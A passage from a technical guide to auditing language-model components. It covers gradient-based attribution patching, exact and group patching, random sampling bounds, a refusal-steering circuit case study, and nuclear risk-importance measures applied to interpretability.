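Gradients from the clean and contrast runs reveal different arrangements of components. Let a and b represent two components, each with value 1 when its activation comes from the clean prompt and 0 when it comes from the contrast prompt. If either component is enough for the behaviour, the metric is a + b − ab, and its gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 on the clean run and 1 on the contrast run. If the behaviour needs both, the metric is ab, and the gradient is b, which is 1 on the clean run and 0 on the contrast run.

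| Arrangement | Gradient on the clean run | Gradient on the contrast run |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both components are needed | 1 | 0 |

An auditor who uses only the clean run would miss both components in the first row, and one who uses only the contrast run would miss both in the second. Ranking each component by the larger of its two absolute scores catches all four. This produces more false positives, especially since AtP* did worse when patching into the contrast run, but exact patching can remove them.

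The audit will still miss some backup heads. A backup head may stay inactive on both prompts because the primary head is working on both, copying a different name on each. The backup's gradient can then be small in both runs.

### From screening to exact tests

There are too many small components to patch every one exactly. Kramár and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Whole layers are few enough to patch directly, and gradients are less reliable for them because patching a layer makes a larger change. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest ordinary patching for layers and gradient screening for heads and neurons.

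An audit needs another way to add low-ranked components to the list, and it can use the reliability score, which compares curvature with slope. Zhang and Wang divided components into four groups by the size of their true effect. In each of the three groups with larger effects, the score was higher for an unreliable estimate than for a reliable one more than 97% of the time. This is encouraging for an audit because vital components have large effects by definition. The score can still fail when a component has one saturated route and one that works normally.

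For estimates close to zero, where a ratio means little, Zhang and Wang advise looking at the absolute error instead. With the earlier notation, the error of attribution patching is at most

½|δᵀHδ| + L‖δ‖³/6,

where L limits how fast the curvature changes along the patch. An auditor can put a component on the list whenever this quantity is large enough to matter. But L has to be estimated. Zhang and Wang did so by measuring curvature at three points along each patch, and the resulting limit on the error beyond the curvature term held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2 2B. Three points can easily miss a narrow jump, so this is a useful warning but not a guarantee.

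When patching the listed components, the auditor should keep the result for every prompt as well as the average. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, such as those that responded to one particular name. If a component moves the margin by 6 on one prompt out of 120 and does nothing on the others, its average effect is 0.05. For a safety behaviour, the result on that prompt may be the most important in the audit.

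### Patching groups

Patching a single component can leave a reliable behaviour intact because another component takes over. The auditor therefore needs to patch groups of components too, but there are far too many groups to try them all.

Kramár and colleagues describe a quick way to search using random groups of components. The method patches large blocks of components, splits those with the largest effects into smaller blocks, and repeats until it reaches single components. If only one of N components matters and each block splits into B parts, the search takes about B × log N / log B forward passes. The best whole number for B is 3, which finds one component among 59,049 (3^10) in about 30 passes.

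That efficiency depends on the components' effects being additive. If a component that supports the answer falls into the same block as one that opposes it, their effects can cancel. The joint effect of a primary component and its backup shows up only if both are in the same block. With 144 heads in random blocks of 12, a given pair has about an 8% chance of sharing a block.

It is better to have a reason for grouping components, for example that several heads attend to the same word and copy it, or that later components read what a primary head writes. The auditor can also remove the strongest components found so far and look for others whose scores rise, as the backup heads' scores did in GPT-2 small.

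### A case study of refusal steering

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) combined edge attribution with several group tests to study steering vectors, which are added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, in this case how readily it refuses. They asked which connections carry a vector's effect through the rest of the network.

The experiment compared the same prompt with and without steering, rather than two different prompts, and kept only the cases in which steering changed whether the model refused. Every comparison therefore included a run in which the behaviour was absent.

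A refusal is a whole reply, so one next-word prediction may not capture it. Cheng and colleagues went through the reply position by position:

1. Find the most likely next word with steering and without it.
2. Skip the position if the two words are the same.
3. Otherwise, use the logit difference between them as the metric.
4. Score every connection with EAP-IG, the averaged form of edge attribution patching, using ten steps between the unsteered and steered states.
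5. Average each connection's scores over the positions and replies.

Each circuit consisted of high-scoring connections, with all the others set to their unsteered activations. Its performance was the percentage of the steering effect on the logit difference that survived, where 0% is the unsteered model and 100% is the fully steered one. The table gives the size of the circuit that reached 85% in each model.

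| Model | Connections considered | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Two controls make this more convincing. In the first, steering only the connections outside the circuit preserved almost none of the effect. This control is particularly useful in an audit because a complete backup among those low-scoring connections would have preserved the effect. In the second, random circuits with twice as many connections recovered less than 10% of the effect in Gemma and Llama.

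Almost none of the highest-scoring connections led to attention queries or keys. Saturated softmaxes could produce that result even if attention mattered, so it needed an independent check. Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores together at their unsteered values, and steering lost only 8.83% of its performance across the three models. This supports the low scores as evidence that steering depends little on redirecting attention, though the model may still need to attend to the right words to refuse at all.

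The circuits have the same limitation, since they show how an added vector takes effect. Ordinary refusal may depend on other connections, including those in layers before the vector is added, which the study left out. Recovering 85% of a logit difference on average also doesn't mean the model refuses 85% of the time. An auditor of ordinary refusal could run the same tests with matched prompts, but would also need to check the full replies.

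### Sampling the components that ranked low

Everything up to this point starts from scores or from guesses about groups. A random sample of the remaining components depends on neither.

Suppose the auditor runs exact patching on 300 randomly chosen low-scored components and finds no large effects. If a share q of the low-scored components had large effects, the chance of this result would be about (1 − q)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when q is about 0.01, so the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the low-scored components have large effects. The same result from a sample of 59 would give a limit of 5%, and from a sample of 3,000, 0.1%. If one of the 300 does have a large effect, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the auditor should look for others like it.

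The auditor must decide before looking at the results what counts as a large effect, for example a fall of 1 logit in the margin. The sample must also be random, because the 300 components just below the cut-off would be poor evidence about those at the bottom.

An upper limit of 1% on the share of vital components still allows 100 of them in a pool of 10,000. If exactly one is vital, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing it, and the auditor would have to patch 9,500 components to have a 95% chance of finding it.

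Large errors in attribution patching can be rare. In a GPT-2 example from Zhang and colleagues, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. An auditor can sample high-risk groups, such as queries and keys, more heavily and calculate a separate limit for each. To combine the groups into one figure, the auditor would need to weight the results by group size.

### Testing every low-ranked component at once

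Kramár and colleagues designed a test that covers all the low-ranked components without patching each one separately. It patches many random subsets and uses statistics to separate the effects:

1. Draw a prompt pair, and put each component into the subset with a small probability p, such as 0.01.
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat for m runs.
4. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average in the runs that included it. The difference, d, estimates its effect.
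5. Choose a size θ and test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ.
6. Find the smallest θ for which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component outside the top-ranked list.

Step 5 uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. Its statistic is

t = (θ − |d|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋),

where s₊ and n₊ are the standard deviation and number of the runs that included the component, and s₋ and n₋ are those of the runs that left it out. Most statistical tests start from the assumption that there is no effect. This one assumes that there is a large missed effect and asks whether the data rule it out.

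Suppose there are 10,000 runs with p = 0.01, so each component is in about 100 of them. If the change in the metric has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, d has a standard error of about 0.05. A component with d = 0.02 then has an upper limit of about 0.10 at 95% confidence. The limit for the whole pool is higher because it depends on the component with the worst result. Among 100,000 components with no effect, chance would produce a largest difference of about 0.23, which gives an overall limit of about 0.31. Four times as many runs would halve this overall limit.

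Kramár and colleagues applied the test to the components outside AtP*'s top 1,024. On a single prompt pair where AtP* had missed a large effect, the test found the largest missed component reasonably early. On a set of many pairs with no large miss, the limit kept falling as they added runs. The test is especially efficient for many prompts because each run can use a different pair, while verifying 1,024 components exactly takes 1,024 forward passes per pair.

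The test relies on the effects of patched components roughly adding up. When they interact in pairs, Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate is

true effect + p × the sum of the component's interactions with all the others.

A small p keeps this bias small, but it also makes backups hard to detect. In the earlier example, removing both the primary head and its backup has an effect 2.7 larger than the sum of their separate effects. With p = 0.01, this interaction adds only 0.027 to the backup's estimate, and the two heads would be in the same subset about once in 10,000 runs. The test can therefore give a low upper limit on single effects and still miss a vital pair.

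Many weak interactions can also distort the estimate. If a component has an interaction of −0.1 with each of 1,000 others, the bias at p = 0.01 is −1, which would cancel a true effect of 1.

Another assumption is that the changes across runs are roughly normally distributed, without a long tail on one side. Kramár and colleagues found that this usually held and suggested a slower but more reliable alternative, a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the recorded runs. A very reliable behaviour may need the bootstrap test, because most subsets may barely affect it while a few destroy it.

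Finally, the test averages changes across prompts, so positive and negative changes can cancel out. A component that raises the margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Running the test separately on different kinds of prompt reduces this problem.

Subset sampling covers every component but assumes that their effects add, whereas random single patches avoid that assumption but cover only a few components. Using both is worthwhile when resources allow, though neither replaces a search for backups.

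### Two measures from reliability engineering

Nuclear engineers have long had to judge the importance of parts that rarely fail. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished two measures by their purpose. Risk reduction worth helps identify the improvements that would lower risk most. Risk achievement worth helps identify the parts that most need maintenance to keep risk at its present level.

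Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines risk achievement worth as the probability that the system fails if a given part has certainly failed, divided by the present probability that the system fails. Fussell-Vesely importance, another common measure, is based on how the system would fail today. It is the probability that, if the system has failed, a failed minimal combination of parts includes the given part. A minimal combination contains only the failures needed to bring the system down.

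Suppose a cooling system needs a valve and at least one of two pumps. The valve has a failure probability of 0.00001, the main pump 0.01 and the backup pump 0.1, and the failures are independent. The system fails if the valve fails or if both pumps fail, so its failure probability is about

0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00101.

The valve accounts for 0.00001 / 0.00101, or about 1%, of this risk. But if the valve is certain to fail, so is the system, and the risk rises from 0.00101 to 1, about 990 times its present level. If the main pump is certain to fail, the backup still works nine times out of ten, and the risk rises to about 99 times its present level.

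| Part | Failure probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 0.00001 | 1% | 990 |
| Main pump | 0.01 | 99% | 99 |
| Backup pump | 0.1 | 99% | 9.9 |

Fussell-Vesely importance is based on present risk, so the valve looks less important by this measure the better it works. Making the valve ten times more reliable reduces its Fussell-Vesely importance to 0.1% but raises its risk achievement worth slightly, to 999.

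The comparison with neural networks is loose but helpful. An average of loss gradients gives most weight to prompts on which the model is already close to failing, much as Fussell-Vesely importance gives most weight to the likely causes of failure today. Exact patching is closer to risk achievement worth, because it measures the consequences of a component losing its normal activation. Neither method measures how likely that loss is. For a network, the auditor would have to consider what might cause the loss, such as further training, pruning or an unusual input.

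A derivative can still measure a part's importance correctly. Engineers also use Birnbaum's measure, the derivative of the system's failure probability with respect to a part's failure probability. It is about 1 for the valve, 0.1 for the main pump and 0.01 for the backup, so it ranks the valve first. When failures are independent, the system's failure probability is a straight-line function of each part's failure probability. The derivative therefore equals the full change in the system's failure probability when a part goes from working perfectly to certain failure. A network's output is rarely a straight-line function of its activations.

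Engineers can combine the measures in a rule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), describes one that puts a part in the high-risk category if any of these conditions holds:

- Its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is above 2.
- Its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1.
- Its risk achievement worth is above 100.

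The improved valve would qualify only through the last condition. A similar rule for networks would keep a component on the list if its gradient score or its exact patch effect was large.

The committee, which advises the US nuclear regulator, also warned that such cut-offs were partly arbitrary and had an unknown relationship to overall risk. It added that a group of components can matter even when no single member does. In the cooling system, for example, losing both pumps is as bad as losing the valve. The committee wanted the experts who make the final classification to see the results of alternative methods and know each method's limits. It also saw merit in a method that starts from success paths, which are the combinations of working parts that keep the system safe and are similar in purpose to circuits in networks.

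### What to report about a low score

"Unimportant" is too vague for an audit report, because it could describe both a component that the auditor patched on every prompt and one whose gradient happened to vanish. The wording should depend on what the auditor did.

| What the auditor did | What the report can state |
|---|---|
| Computed a gradient score only | The estimated effect is small, and nobody has measured the true effect |
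| Found the same activation on both prompts | This contrast did not test the component |
| Patched the component alone | The largest change in the margin on any prompt, and the average |
| Patched it in groups | Which groups, and how the margin changed for each |
| Left it in a pool and sampled the pool | The size of the sample, the definition of a large effect, and the limit on the share of such components |

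Each statement should also specify the behaviour and metric, the prompts and their margins, the source of the replacement activations, and the run that supplied any gradients. For example, a report might state that replacing a head's output on 200 refused requests with its output on matched harmless requests never lowered the margin by more than 0.2 logits, and that the auditor did not patch the head together with others. A reader could then see that the result does not show what would happen if that head were removed along with ten more.

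The report should also name the exact version of the model, because further training could weaken a primary component and leave the behaviour dependent on a backup that scored zero in the audit.
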